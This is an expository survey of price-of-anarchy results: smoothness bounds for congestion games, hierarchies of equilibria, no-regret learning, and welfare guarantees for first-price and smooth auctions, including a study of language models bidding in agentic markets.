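Tardos uses the same method to explain why selfish traffic never takes longer in total than an optimal plan for twice as much traffic. Let $f$ be the equilibrium traffic, $g$ any plan for twice the traffic, and $C$ the total travel time. Everyone in equilibrium is on a fastest route, so sending $g$ over the roads at their equilibrium delays would take at least $2C(f)$. On each road, either $g_e \le f_e$ or the delay at $f_e$ is no higher than the delay at $g_e$. Either way, $g_e d_e(f_e) \le f_e d_e(f_e) + g_e d_e(g_e)$. Summing over the roads gives $2C(f) \le C(f) + C(g)$, and therefore $C(f) \le C(g)$. This is smoothness with $\lambda = \mu = 1$, which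 gives no bound on the ordinary price of anarchy.

### Four kinds of equilibrium

In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise independently. A mediator can instead coordinate their choices by drawing an outcome from a distribution that everybody knows and privately recommending to each player her part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by deviating from her recommendation once she has seen it. One of Tardos's examples is a traffic light that gives each of two drivers a green light half the time. A driver who sees red would crash if she went ahead.

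A coarse correlated equilibrium meets a weaker condition. Before seeing her recommendation, no player expects to do better by committing to one fixed action than by agreeing to follow the recommendation.

Each of these classes contains the one before. A pure equilibrium is a mixed one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and a mixed equilibrium is a correlated one whose recommendations are independent. A player who cannot gain by switching after any recommendation also cannot gain by a switch she fixes in advance, so every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated.

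Roughgarden illustrates the differences with four players who each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5. A player's cost is the number of players on her resource.

| How the players choose | Expected cost per player | Smallest class it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| All on different resources | 1 | Pure |
| Each at random, independently | 3/2 | Mixed |
| A random outcome with two players on one resource and one on each of two others | 3/2 | Correlated |
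| The same, but the three resources are either 0, 2 and 4 or 1, 3 and 5 | 3/2 | Coarse correlated |

In the last case, a player told to use resource 2 knows that resource 3 is empty and could cut her cost to 1 by moving there, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. If she must commit to resource 3 in advance, it is empty half the time, and otherwise she shares it with one other player on average. Her expected cost is then $3/2$, the same as if she follows the recommendations.

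The $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ bound holds for all four classes. Let $\sigma$ be a coarse correlated equilibrium and take expectations over the outcomes $s$ that it produces:

$$E[\text{cost}(s)] = \sum_i E[C_i(s)] \le \sum_i E[C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})] \le \lambda\,\text{cost}(s^*) + \mu\,E[\text{cost}(s)].$$

The first inequality holds because $s_i^*$ is a fixed action that player $i$ could have committed to in advance. The second holds because smoothness applies to every outcome that $\sigma$ might produce, and therefore to their average. Rearranging gives the same bound as before. Roughgarden calls this an extension theorem.

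The larger classes are useful because they require less of the players. Computer scientists have strong evidence that no fast method can find a mixed equilibrium in every game. Correlated equilibria are easy to compute, and players can reach them by simple kinds of learning.

### Players who are still learning

Suppose the same players play the game once a day for $T$ days. A player's regret is her average cost minus the average cost she would have had by playing the best single action every day, given what the others did. Her regret vanishes if this difference falls to zero or below as $T$ grows.

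Simple rules can achieve this whatever the other players do. Tardos describes one called multiplicative weights. The player gives each action a weight, and after each day she multiplies that weight by $(1-\varepsilon)^c$, where $c$ is what the action would have cost that day. She then chooses her next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Actions with high costs become less likely, and a small $\varepsilon$ stops her from overreacting to a single day.

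Let $s^t$ be the outcome on day $t$ and $r_i$ player $i$'s regret after $T$ days. On average she pays at most $r_i$ more than she would have paid by always choosing $s_i^*$. Adding this up over the players and applying smoothness to each day gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \text{cost}(s^t) \le \lambda\,\text{cost}(s^*) + \mu\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \text{cost}(s^t) + \sum_i r_i,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \text{cost}(s^t) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,\text{cost}(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i r_i.$$

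For drivers on roads with affine delays, the average total travel time is at most $5/2$ times the optimum plus $3/2$ times the drivers' combined regret. As regret approaches zero, the bound approaches $5/2$ times the optimum.

This holds even if play never settles down. If the players in the six-resource example cycle forever through the outcomes of the coarse correlated equilibrium, none of them has any regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that, in general, players have no regret exactly when the frequencies of the outcomes they reach form a coarse correlated equilibrium.

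The method in *Cautious Optimism* (2025) speeds up learning by keeping a player's total regret nearly constant as the number of rounds, $T$, grows, so her average regret falls almost in proportion to $1/T$. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers players who meet a stricter standard, doing well even against a benchmark that may change its action over time. The smoothness bound is still the best possible guarantee for these players in several standard classes of games, including congestion games with affine costs.

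The theorem assumes vanishing regret, but some plausible learners violate this assumption. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies many small users who react strongly to the delays they experience. When delays grow like $x^p$, the average delay can reach $2^p$ times the optimum, far above the price of anarchy. For example, suppose there are two identical roads, and each day all drivers take the one that was empty the day before. If a road takes an hour when everyone uses it, every trip takes an hour, while an even split would take $(1/2)^p$ hours. A driver who stayed on one road would have it almost to herself every other day, so the drivers who switch have large regret and the theorem does not cover them.

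The bound also weakens gradually if players are only close to equilibrium. Suppose each player's cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times what it would be after her best switch. The same proof then gives a ratio of at most $(1+\varepsilon)\lambda/(1-\mu(1+\varepsilon))$, which is $(5+5\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ for affine delays. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 2.9.

### Why congestion games allow no better bound

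Roughgarden proved that the method's generality does not weaken its bounds in congestion games. In these games, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it.

The tightness theorem applies to all congestion games whose cost functions come from a given set, provided these functions are never negative and never fall as the number of users grows. It states that the highest price of anarchy for pure equilibria in these games equals the lowest $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ for which they are all $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth. Using more facts about pure equilibria therefore cannot improve the bound for the whole class, and the worst case for the class is the same for all four kinds of equilibrium.

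The proof first reduces smoothness to a condition on single resources. For every cost function $c$ and all possible numbers of users, $x$ in equilibrium and $x^*$ in the optimum, it requires

$$c(x+1)\,x^* \le \lambda\,c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\,c(x)\,x.$$

If $c(x) = x$ and each resource has at most two users, only three of these conditions matter: $\lambda \ge 1$, $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$ and $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$. The ratio $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ is lowest when the last two hold with equality, which gives $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$.

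Those two lines also show how to construct a worst case. One comes from a resource with one user in both outcomes, and the other from a resource with two users in equilibrium and one in the optimum. Roughgarden combines three resources of the first kind, $u_0, u_1, u_2$, with three of the second, $v_0, v_1, v_2$. Player $i$, for $i = 0, 1, 2$, can use either $\{u_i, v_i\}$ or $\{u_{i+1}, v_{i+1}, v_{i+2}\}$, where the numbering starts again at 0 after 2. If all three players choose their small sets, each has a cost of $1 + 1 = 2$. If all choose their large sets, each has a cost of $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. A player who switches alone from the large set to the small one becomes the second user of $u_i$ and the third user of $v_i$, and still has a cost of $2 + 3 = 5$. The large sets are therefore an equilibrium with a ratio of $5/2$.

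The construction needs both kinds of resource. Switching would raise a player's cost on the $u$ resources from 1 to 2 and lower her cost on the $v$ resources from 4 to 3. These changes cancel, so she is indifferent. Roughgarden's general proof arranges two rings of resources in the same way for any set of cost functions.

The theorem concerns the worst game in a class, so the four kinds of equilibrium can still differ within a single game. In the six-resource example, the pure equilibria are optimal, while the others have a cost 50 per cent higher.

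Smoothness gives the best possible bounds in some games with payoffs too. If $\Pi_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $W$ is welfare, the condition becomes

$$\sum_i \Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda\,W(s^*) - \mu\,W(s),$$

and every equilibrium achieves at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimal welfare. Roughgarden applies this to Vetta's model of firms that choose where to open. Each firm earns at least what its presence adds to welfare, the firms together earn no more than the total welfare, and extra sites bring diminishing returns. Then $\lambda = \mu = 1$ and the bound is $1/2$.

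A small example attains the bound of $1/2$. Serving each of two towns, A and B, creates welfare of 1. Firm 1 can open in either town, but firm 2 can only open in A. If both firms open in A and firm 1 wins all the customers, firm 1 has no reason to move, since it would also earn 1 in B. Welfare is then 1, but it would be 2 if firm 1 opened in B. *The power of mediators* (2025) extends the bound to versions of these games with private types.

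### Objectives and games outside the method

The first line of the smoothness proof requires total cost to be no more than the sum of the players' costs. The maximum load on parallel links meets this condition, but the method gives no useful bound for it. Suppose each of $m$ agents with one unit of traffic has a link to herself. The delays add up to $m$, while the maximum load is 1. Taking this outcome as both $s$ and $s^*$ shows that $\lambda + \mu$ would have to be at least $m$. The best bound obtainable is then $m$, which is trivial because no assignment of these agents can have a higher ratio. A bound for pure equilibria could not have carried over to mixed equilibria anyway, because randomising makes the maximum load much worse.

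Adding payoffs also requires a common unit. Without one, multiplying a player's payoffs by 10 changes total welfare and the smoothness parameters, but not her behaviour. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) replaces the sum with a weighted product of payoffs. Rescaling one player's payoffs then multiplies the product by the same factor in every outcome, so the price of anarchy stays the same. The paper's version of smoothness also gives bounds that extend to coarse correlated equilibria.

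The choice of zero matters for costs as well. The $5/2$ bound requires $b_e \ge 0$, and Piliouras and colleagues show that without this condition the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even if every cost that players can face is positive and rises with use. Suppose resources $p$ and $q$ each cost 0.01 for a single user and 1.01 per person for two, while $r$ costs 0.01 for one and 1 per person for two. Player 1 chooses between $\{p\}$ and $\{q, r\}$, and player 2 between $\{q\}$ and $\{p, r\}$. If both choose their larger sets, each pays 1.01 and would still pay 1.01 after switching alone. If both choose their single resources, each pays 0.01. The ratio is 101, and a smaller cost for single users would make it larger. These cost functions are straight lines that would fall below zero if extended to zero users. Piliouras and colleagues argue that such costs are realistic for a machine that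 needs a pause between jobs.

Because the inequality must hold at every outcome, smoothness arguments also cannot prove bounds that hold only for pure equilibria. On parallel links with affine delays, the total delay in a pure equilibrium is at most $4/3$ of the optimum. For example, suppose one link takes as many hours as it has users and the other always takes 2 hours. If two agents both use the first link, each takes 2 hours and cannot gain by moving. Their total delay is 4, while splitting up would reduce it to 3. A smoothness argument cannot prove the $4/3$ bound because the bound would then also apply to mixed equilibria, and in the coin-tossing equilibrium on two identical links, the expected total delay is $3/2$ of the optimum. Proofs of the $4/3$ bound use facts that hold only in pure equilibria, such as that these equilibria minimise a potential function.

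In some games the method gives no bound. Suppose people build links to one another, and anyone who is cut off from the others suffers an infinite cost. With two people, let $s$ be the outcome in which the first builds the link and $s^*$ the outcome in which the second builds it. Both people are connected in either outcome, but if the first person alone switches from $s$ to $s^*$, nobody builds the link and her cost is infinite, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ can satisfy the inequality. Researchers have still found useful bounds for pure equilibria in such games by considering switches that depend on what the other players are doing.

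In one intermediate method, Syrgkanis and Tardos let a player's hypothetical switch depend on her own current action. The resulting bounds extend to correlated equilibria, where she knows her recommended action when she considers switching, but generally not to coarse correlated equilibria, where she must decide whether to switch before seeing it.

Smoothness also cannot give tighter bounds for refinements, which are stricter definitions of equilibrium that exclude, for example, equilibria that small mistakes would upset. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes that researchers know less about the price of anarchy for refined equilibria. It derives lower bounds for congestion games with polynomial costs from results on how hard it is to approximate the optimal cost.

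### How fragile the worst cases are

In both of the games that attain $5/2$, every player is indifferent between her equilibrium action and her action in the social optimum. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that, under mild conditions on the cost functions, the same is true of every congestion game that attains the worst case for its class. The result holds even when a planner charges tolls.

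They measure how firmly players prefer an equilibrium by its stability margin $S$. This is the total that players would lose by switching to their optimal actions, each on her own, divided by the total cost in equilibrium. Without tolls, the sum of costs after these switches is $(1+S)\,\text{cost}(s)$, and smoothness then gives

$$\text{cost}(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu+S}\,\text{cost}(s^*).$$

For affine delays, the limit falls from 2.5 at $S = 0$ to about 1.43 at $S = 0.5$, and at $S = 1$ the equilibrium must be optimal. Hill and colleagues also give a linear program that sometimes produces a smaller limit than this formula.

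They conclude that worst-case equilibria are likely to be rare, because they require fine-tuning. The exact worst case does require fine-tuning, but games close to it need much less. If the $u$ resources in the three-player game cost 10 per cent more, each player's cost is 5.1 in the bad equilibrium and would be 5.2 if she switched, so she strictly prefers to stay. The ratio is still about 2.43.

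Piliouras and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that players would stay in such an equilibrium. They show that the worst equilibria in both the four-driver network and the three-player game are unstable under a broad class of learning processes. In the three-player game, for example, if player 0 switches to her small set, her cost stays at 5. Player 1 can then cut her cost from 5 to 3 by switching too, and player 2 can cut hers from 6 to 4. Once two players have switched, the third can cut her cost from 6 to 2 by switching, which brings them to the optimum. The same happens in the version with higher-cost $u$ resources if one player switches by mistake.

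Piliouras and colleagues also object to coarse correlated equilibrium as a description of sensible play. They construct learning rules whose average regret vanishes even though players use only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. This does not weaken the guarantee for congestion games, since the bound covers such outcomes and a pure equilibrium already attains the worst case.

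## The price of anarchy when types are private

In the congestion games of the previous sections, every driver knows what journeys the others have to make, but bidders in an auction usually know only their own values. The same bidding plans may give an object to the right person for one set of values and to the wrong person for another, so a measure of efficiency has to combine many possible outcomes. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) credits Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira with pioneering the study of such a measure, the Bayesian price of anarchy, in 2008.

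### Two worst cases and two averages

Roughgarden and colleagues define the price of anarchy of an auction format as

$$\text{PoA} = \inf_{F,\,s}\; \frac{E_{v \sim F}\big[W(s(v); v)\big]}{E_{v \sim F}\big[\text{Opt}(v)\big]}.$$

Here $v$ is the list of the bidders' values, $F$ is its prior distribution, and $s$ is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium for that prior. $W$ is welfare in equilibrium and $\text{Opt}$ is the highest possible welfare. With a single object, $W$ is the winner's value and $\text{Opt}$ is the highest value among the bidders. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest number the ratio reaches or approaches.

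For each prior, the definition takes the equilibrium with the lowest expected welfare, and then takes the number of bidders and the prior for which that equilibrium compares worst with the optimum. The values are drawn at random from the prior, not chosen as a worst case, and both the numerator and the denominator are averages over these draws.

The price of anarchy with private types depends on which priors are allowed. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, distinguishes a version in which the players' types must be independent from one in which they may be correlated. Allowing correlation can lower the ratio but not raise it, because the worst case is then taken over more priors. Independent priors include those that put all the probability on one list of values, which everybody then knows. The guarantee for private, independent values therefore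 cannot be better than the guarantee for known values.

The benchmark is a planner who sees every value. In Myerson's bargaining example no mediator could match such a planner, but an auctioneer with one object can. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than bidding her true value, and the object goes to whoever values it most. But this second-price auction also has bad equilibria. Suppose two bidders know each other's values. The first values the object at 1 and bids 0, and the second values it at 0 and bids 1. The first would have to pay 1 to win, so she gains nothing by raising her bid, and the object goes to the bidder who has no use for it. The price of anarchy of the second-price auction is therefore 0 unless we assume that bidders never bid above their values.

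### Bidders with different prospects

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. The earlier example, in which two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 each bid half their values, has a ratio of 1. Whenever the bidders' values are independent and have the same distribution, the only equilibrium is efficient. With independent values, a loss can therefore arise only if the distributions differ between bidders.

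Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's is uniform between 0 and 2. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium bids as

$$s_1(v_1) = \frac{4}{3v_1}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{3}{4}v_1^2}\right), \qquad s_2(v_2) = \frac{4}{3v_2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{3}{4}v_2^2} - 1\right).$$

They credit the example to Vickrey's 1961 paper on auctions. In *Asymmetric Auctions*, Maskin and Riley trace the case of two uniform distributions to Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik (1967), because Vickrey assumed that one bidder's value was public. Kaplan and Zamir (2007) found formulas for any two uniform distributions in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*.

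The bids are easier to check in reverse. Solving the formulas for the values shows that bidder 1 bids $b$ when her value is $8b/(4+3b^2)$, and bidder 2 does so when hers is $8b/(4-3b^2)$. If bidder 1 has value $v$ and bids $b$, she wins when bidder 2's value is below $8b/(4-3b^2)$, which has probability $4b/(4-3b^2)$. Her expected payoff is therefore

$$(v-b)\,\frac{4b}{4-3b^2},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $v = 8b/(4+3b^2)$, as required. The same calculation works for bidder 2.

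Both bidders bid between 0 and $2/3$, but bidder 1 faces the stronger rival and so bids more at any given value. With a value of 1, bidder 1 would bid 0.67 and bidder 2 only 0.43. The object can therefore go to the bidder who values it less. If bidder 1's value is 0.8 and bidder 2's is 1.1, they bid about 0.465 and 0.462, so bidder 1 wins and welfare is 0.8, which is 73 per cent of the optimal 1.1.

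Such mistakes are uncommon. Bidder 1 wins whenever $v_2$ is below $v_1/\sqrt{1-\frac{3}{4}v_1^2}$, and integrating over the values shows that the bidder with the lower value wins in one auction out of twelve. Expected welfare is about 1.063 and the expected optimum is $13/12$, or about 1.083, so the ratio used in the price of anarchy is about 98.1 per cent.

### The ratio of expectations

One could instead compute the ratio for each pair of values and then take the average. In this auction, that gives about 98.4 per cent. The two figures differ because the ratio of expectations gives more weight to auctions with more at stake:

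$$\frac{E[W]}{E[\text{Opt}]} = \frac{E\big[\text{Opt}\cdot (W/\text{Opt})\big]}{E[\text{Opt}]}.$$

The mistakes here tend to happen when the optimum is above average, so they count for slightly more in the ratio of expectations.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose that in 99 cases out of 100 the optimum is 1 and the equilibrium attains it. In the remaining case the optimum is 99 and the equilibrium attains half of it. The average ratio is 99.5 per cent, but the ratio of expectations is only 75 per cent. If the same auction is repeated many times, the ratio of expectations is the share of the total available value that the auctions deliver, which is usually what a planner who adds up welfare cares about.

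Both figures are averages over the bidders' values, so the losses for particular values can be much larger. When bidder 1's value is 1, she makes the highest possible bid and always wins, although her rival's value is higher half the time. Welfare is then 1, while the optimum averages 1.25, a ratio of 80 per cent. If her rival's value is almost 2, the ratio is just above 50 per cent. The waste ratio, by contrast, gives a separate figure for each type.

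### A guarantee from bidding half one's value

Most auctions with unequal bidders have no known formula for the equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues show that every equilibrium of a first-price auction nevertheless achieves at least half of the optimal expected welfare. Their proof uses only the fact that no bidder in equilibrium can gain by switching to a bid of half her value.

Let $p$ be the highest bid in equilibrium, and suppose that a bidder with value $v_i$ bids $v_i/2$ while the others keep to their plans. If she wins, she gains $v_i/2$. If she loses, her payoff is zero, and someone else has bid at least $v_i/2$, so $v_i/2 - p$ is zero or negative. In either case, her payoff is at least $v_i/2 - p$ and is never negative.

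Now add up these hypothetical payoffs, with each bidder deviating on her own. The bidder with the highest value gets at least $\frac{1}{2}\text{Opt}(v) - p$ and each of the others gets at least 0, so the sum is at least $\frac{1}{2}\text{Opt}(v) - p$. In equilibrium, bidding half her value cannot raise any bidder's expected payoff, whatever her value is. Averaging over all values therefore gives

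$$E\Big[\sum_i u_i\Big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}E[\text{Opt}(v)] - E[p],$$

where $u_i$ is bidder $i$'s payoff in equilibrium. The winner pays $p$ to the seller, so welfare is the sum of the bidders' payoffs plus $p$. Adding $E[p]$ to both sides gives

$$E[W] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}E[\text{Opt}(v)].$$

A bidder can bid half her value without knowing whether her value is the highest, because that bid depends only on her own type. The proof does not require the values to be independent, so the bound also holds when they are correlated. This bound is a special case of a general theorem about smooth auctions.

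The proof also shows why the guarantee is about averages. A bidder chooses her bid before she knows her rivals' values, so equilibrium ensures only that she cannot gain on average over those values by changing her bid. For a particular list of values, she may well regret her bid. Bidder 2 with a value of 1.1 would have raised her bid from 0.462 to 0.47 if she had known that her rival's value was 0.8.

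### Improving the bound with a random bid

A fixed bid of $v/2$ earns more than the proof needs against some rival bids and nothing against others. Take a bidder with a value of 1. If the highest rival bid is 0.2, she gains 0.5 by bidding one half, although the proof needs only 0.3. If the highest rival bid is 0.55, she gains nothing. In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) instead draw the bid at random from a range, so that less of the gain goes unused in the proof.

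Their hypothetical bid is random, with density $1/(v-x)$ at each bid $x$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)v$. A win at $x$ is worth $v-x$, which exactly cancels the density. If the highest rival bid is $p$, within the same range, the expected gain is

$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v} (v-x)\,\frac{1}{v-x}\,dx = \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)v - p.$$

If $p$ is above the range, she gains nothing, but the right-hand side is then negative, so her expected gain is always at least $(1-1/e)v - p$. Substituting this for $v/2 - p$ in the earlier proof raises the guarantee from $1/2$ to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63.2 per cent.

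The constant comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. If the bids ranged up to $cv$, their total probability would be

$$\int_0^{cv}\frac{dx}{v-x} = \ln\frac{1}{1-c},$$

which equals 1 when $c = 1 - 1/e$. For the bidder with a value of 1, the random bid gains 0.432 on average against a rival bid of 0.2, and 0.082 against 0.55.

Roughgarden and colleagues report that $1-1/e$ is the best possible bound when values may be correlated, citing an example that Syrgkanis found in 2014.

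### The exact constant for independent values

The survey by Roughgarden and colleagues left open whether the bound could be improved for independent values. The worst example then known, from *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2014), had a ratio of about 0.869. *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) raised the guarantee to 0.743 by using independence to account more carefully for the welfare from winners who do not have the highest value. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) then proved that the price of anarchy is exactly $1 - 1/e^2$, or about 0.865.

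A smoothness proof could not have established this constant. Such a proof does not use independence, so its bound must also hold for correlated values, for which $1-1/e$ is exact.

Jin and Lu avoid solving for equilibria by starting from the bids and working back to the values. Let $G(b)$ be the probability that all of a bidder's rivals bid below $b$. A bidder with value $v$ chooses $b$ to maximise $(v-b)\,G(b)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

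$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{G'(b)}.$$

The distributions of her rivals' bids thus determine the value behind each of her own bids. In the symmetric example, $G(b) = 2b$, so $v = 2b$ and she bids half her value. A set of bid distributions comes from some equilibrium if the values calculated this way never fall as the bids rise, although the lowest bid needs separate treatment. Jin and Lu can therefore search over bid distributions instead of finding every equilibrium for every prior.

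They narrow the search by changing an arbitrary equilibrium in steps that never raise its ratio. They rearrange the curves that link bids to values so that one bidder has the highest value at every bid, and approximate the curves by step functions. They then remove the jumps in the top bidder's curve one at a time. At each jump they construct two simpler candidates and show that at least one has a ratio no higher than before. When no jumps remain, the top bidder has a single fixed value, and they can replace all her rivals with many small bidders, each with almost no chance of winning. They then use the calculus of variations to find exactly which distribution of the top bidder's bids minimises welfare.

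A simpler auction from the same paper shows why a bidder with a fixed high value can lose. One bidder's value is always 1, and her only rival's value is uniform between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, she chooses her bid at random between 0.5 and 0.75, because her rival could easily beat a predictable bid below his highest values. If his value is 0.75, he bids $2/3$ and wins 55 per cent of the time. Over all his possible values, welfare is about 96 per cent of the optimum. If her value were 2 instead, in one equilibrium she would always bid 1 and win.

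In the worst case, the top bidder again has a value of 1, but faces the crowd. The crowd's highest bid is at most $b$ with probability

$$\frac{4/e^2}{1-b} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le b \le 1 - \frac{4}{e^2} \approx 0.459.$$

The top bidder's expected payoff is $(1-b)$ times this probability, which equals $4/e^2$, or about 0.54, for every bid $b$ in this range. She is therefore willing to bid at random, and in the worst equilibrium she bids 0 a quarter of the time. Integrating over the bids shows that about a third of the time the winner is someone from the crowd, whose value averages about 0.59. The expected loss is $1/e^2$, or about 0.135. The ratio approaches this limit as the crowd grows.

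### Bad equilibria or bad priors?

The worst-case auction also has equilibria that are fully efficient. One might therefore object, as Chung and colleagues did in the case of jobs on machines, that real players would not end up in the bad one. Jin and Lu (2022), in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*, show that this objection fails here. They change the distribution of values slightly, so that a bad equilibrium becomes the only equilibrium, with a ratio as close to $1-1/e^2$ as one likes. They do the same for correlated values. The best equilibrium therefore has the same guarantee as the worst:

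| Bidders' values | Worst equilibrium, worst prior | Best equilibrium, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Private and independent | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Private, possibly correlated | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The first row shows that private information is essential to the loss, since every Nash equilibrium is efficient when all the values are known.

Smoothness bounds also apply to coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker condition under which the choice of equilibrium matters much more. Jin and Lu also consider these equilibria with private values. The best is always fully efficient, but the worst can have a ratio as low as $1-1/e$, even when values are independent, if bidders may bid above their values. The better guarantee of $1 - 1/e^2$ therefore does not extend to bidders who merely have no regret.

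For Bayes–Nash equilibria, a sceptic has to argue that the prior is unrealistic. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, do this for markets in which AI models bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Suppose at least two bidders always have values of at least a share $\alpha$ of the expected optimum. If nobody bids above her value, competition between these two keeps the winning bid, and so the winner's value, at or above that floor. The equilibrium preserves all of the floor and at least $1-1/e$ of the rest, so the ratio is at least

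$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right) = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{e}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, this is about 82 per cent. A floor that sometimes fails gives a weaker guarantee, but extra competitors partly offset this. If the floor is 90 per cent of the expected optimum and holds nine times in ten, the guarantee stays at the usual 63 per cent with two bidders above the floor, but rises to about 74 per cent with four and about 84 per cent with sixteen. Trivedi and colleagues also prove that the bound of $1-1/e^2$ holds approximately when values are nearly independent. They expect near-independence to be common once bidders have seen the prompt, because they then know its difficulty, which affects all of them.

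They simulated a market with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus its running cost. The approximate equilibrium they found achieved 99.2 per cent of the optimal welfare, and another, selected for low welfare, achieved 98.8 per cent. Their theorem guaranteed only 79.9 per cent for this market.

Losses were larger in a market of four models that resembled the theoretical worst case, with one strong bidder and three weak ones. The equilibrium selected for its low welfare fell 5.1 per cent short of the optimal welfare. In a similar market with two strong models and two weak ones, the loss was 0.8 per cent.

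## Smooth auctions: carrying bounds over to private types

The proof that a first-price auction achieves at least half of the optimal welfare needs only one hypothetical bid for each bidder. Many other auctions allow the same kind of proof, including auctions that sell several goods at once. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore made the proof's central inequality the definition of a smooth auction. An analyst checks the inequality for known values and fixed bids, and general theorems then extend the resulting bound to bidders with private types.

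### Revenue in place of welfare

Let $R(a)$ be the total amount that players pay when their actions are $a$. An auction is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, for $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\mu \ge 1$, if for every list of values $v$ each player has a deviation $a_i^*(v)$, possibly random, such that

$$\sum_i E\big[u_i(a_i^*(v), a_{-i}; v_i)\big] \;\ge\; \lambda\,\text{Opt}(v) - \mu\,R(a)$$

for every action profile $a$. The deviations may depend on everybody's values but not on anybody's actions. A first-price auction is $(1/2, 1)$-smooth if bidders deviate to half their values, and $(1-1/e, 1)$-smooth if they use the random bid described earlier.

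Now suppose that $a$ is an equilibrium and everybody knows the values. No player can gain by deviating, so the sum of the players' payoffs is at least the right-hand side. The seller receives the payments, so welfare $W$ is the players' payoffs plus revenue. Adding $R(a)$ to both sides gives

$$W(a) \ge \lambda\,\text{Opt}(v) - (\mu - 1)\,R(a).$$

If $\mu = 1$, the revenue term disappears. If $\mu$ is larger, the proof needs one more fact. Players can stay out of the auction, so none of them expects a loss in equilibrium, and total payments cannot exceed welfare. Replacing $R(a)$ with $W(a)$ and rearranging gives

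$$W(a) \ge \frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,\text{Opt}(v).$$

The step that adds revenue back would fail if the bids were burned.

Greedy auctions have $\mu$ above 1. In these auctions, players can bid for bundles of goods, and the auctioneer accepts bids one at a time by a priority rule because finding the best combination would take too long. Winners pay their bids, and revenue is always at least $1/c$ of the highest possible total. Let $\theta_i$ be the lowest bid with which player $i$ would win her bundle in the optimal allocation. Lucier and Borodin proved that these thresholds add up to at most $c\,R(a)$. Syrgkanis (2012), in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, lets each player bid half her value for that bundle and nothing for any other. As in the first-price auction, she gets at least half her value, minus $\theta_i$. Summing over players gives $\frac{1}{2}\text{Opt}(v) - c\,R(a)$,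 so the auction is $(1/2, c)$-smooth and the guarantee is $1/(2c)$. With $c = 2$, this is 25 per cent. Tardos, in *Price of Anarchy of Practical Auctions*, lists parameters for these auctions that raise the guarantee to $(1-e^{-c})/c$, or about 43 per cent.

The second-price auction is not smooth for any positive $\lambda$. In the bad equilibrium described earlier, the winner pays nothing, so revenue is 0, and neither bidder has a deviation with a positive payoff. The left side of the inequality is then at most 0, while the right side is the positive number $\lambda\,\text{Opt}(v)$. Analysts fix this by replacing revenue with the sum of the winning bids. If players never bid above their values, the winning bids cannot exceed welfare, and the guarantee becomes $\lambda/(1+\mu)$.

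### Deviating against imaginary rivals

Two goods, A and B, are on sale in separate first-price auctions, and two bidders each want only one good. Bidder 1 values A at 10 and B at 8. Bidder 2 values one good at 10 and the other at 3, and is equally likely to prefer either. If bidder 2 prefers A, the best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 1, for a welfare of 18. If bidder 2 prefers B, the best allocation gives B to bidder 2 and A to bidder 1, for a welfare of 20.

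If the values are known, a smoothness proof can use a deviation in which bidder 1 bids half her value for the good she should get (4 for B or 5 for A). She cannot carry out this deviation if the values are private, because she doesn't know which good she should get.

Bidder 1 can instead toss a coin to invent a type for her rival, and then bid as if that type were real. Roughgarden and colleagues trace this idea to Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira. Bidder 1 will sometimes bid for the wrong good, but if types are independent, the guarantee is the same as when values are known.

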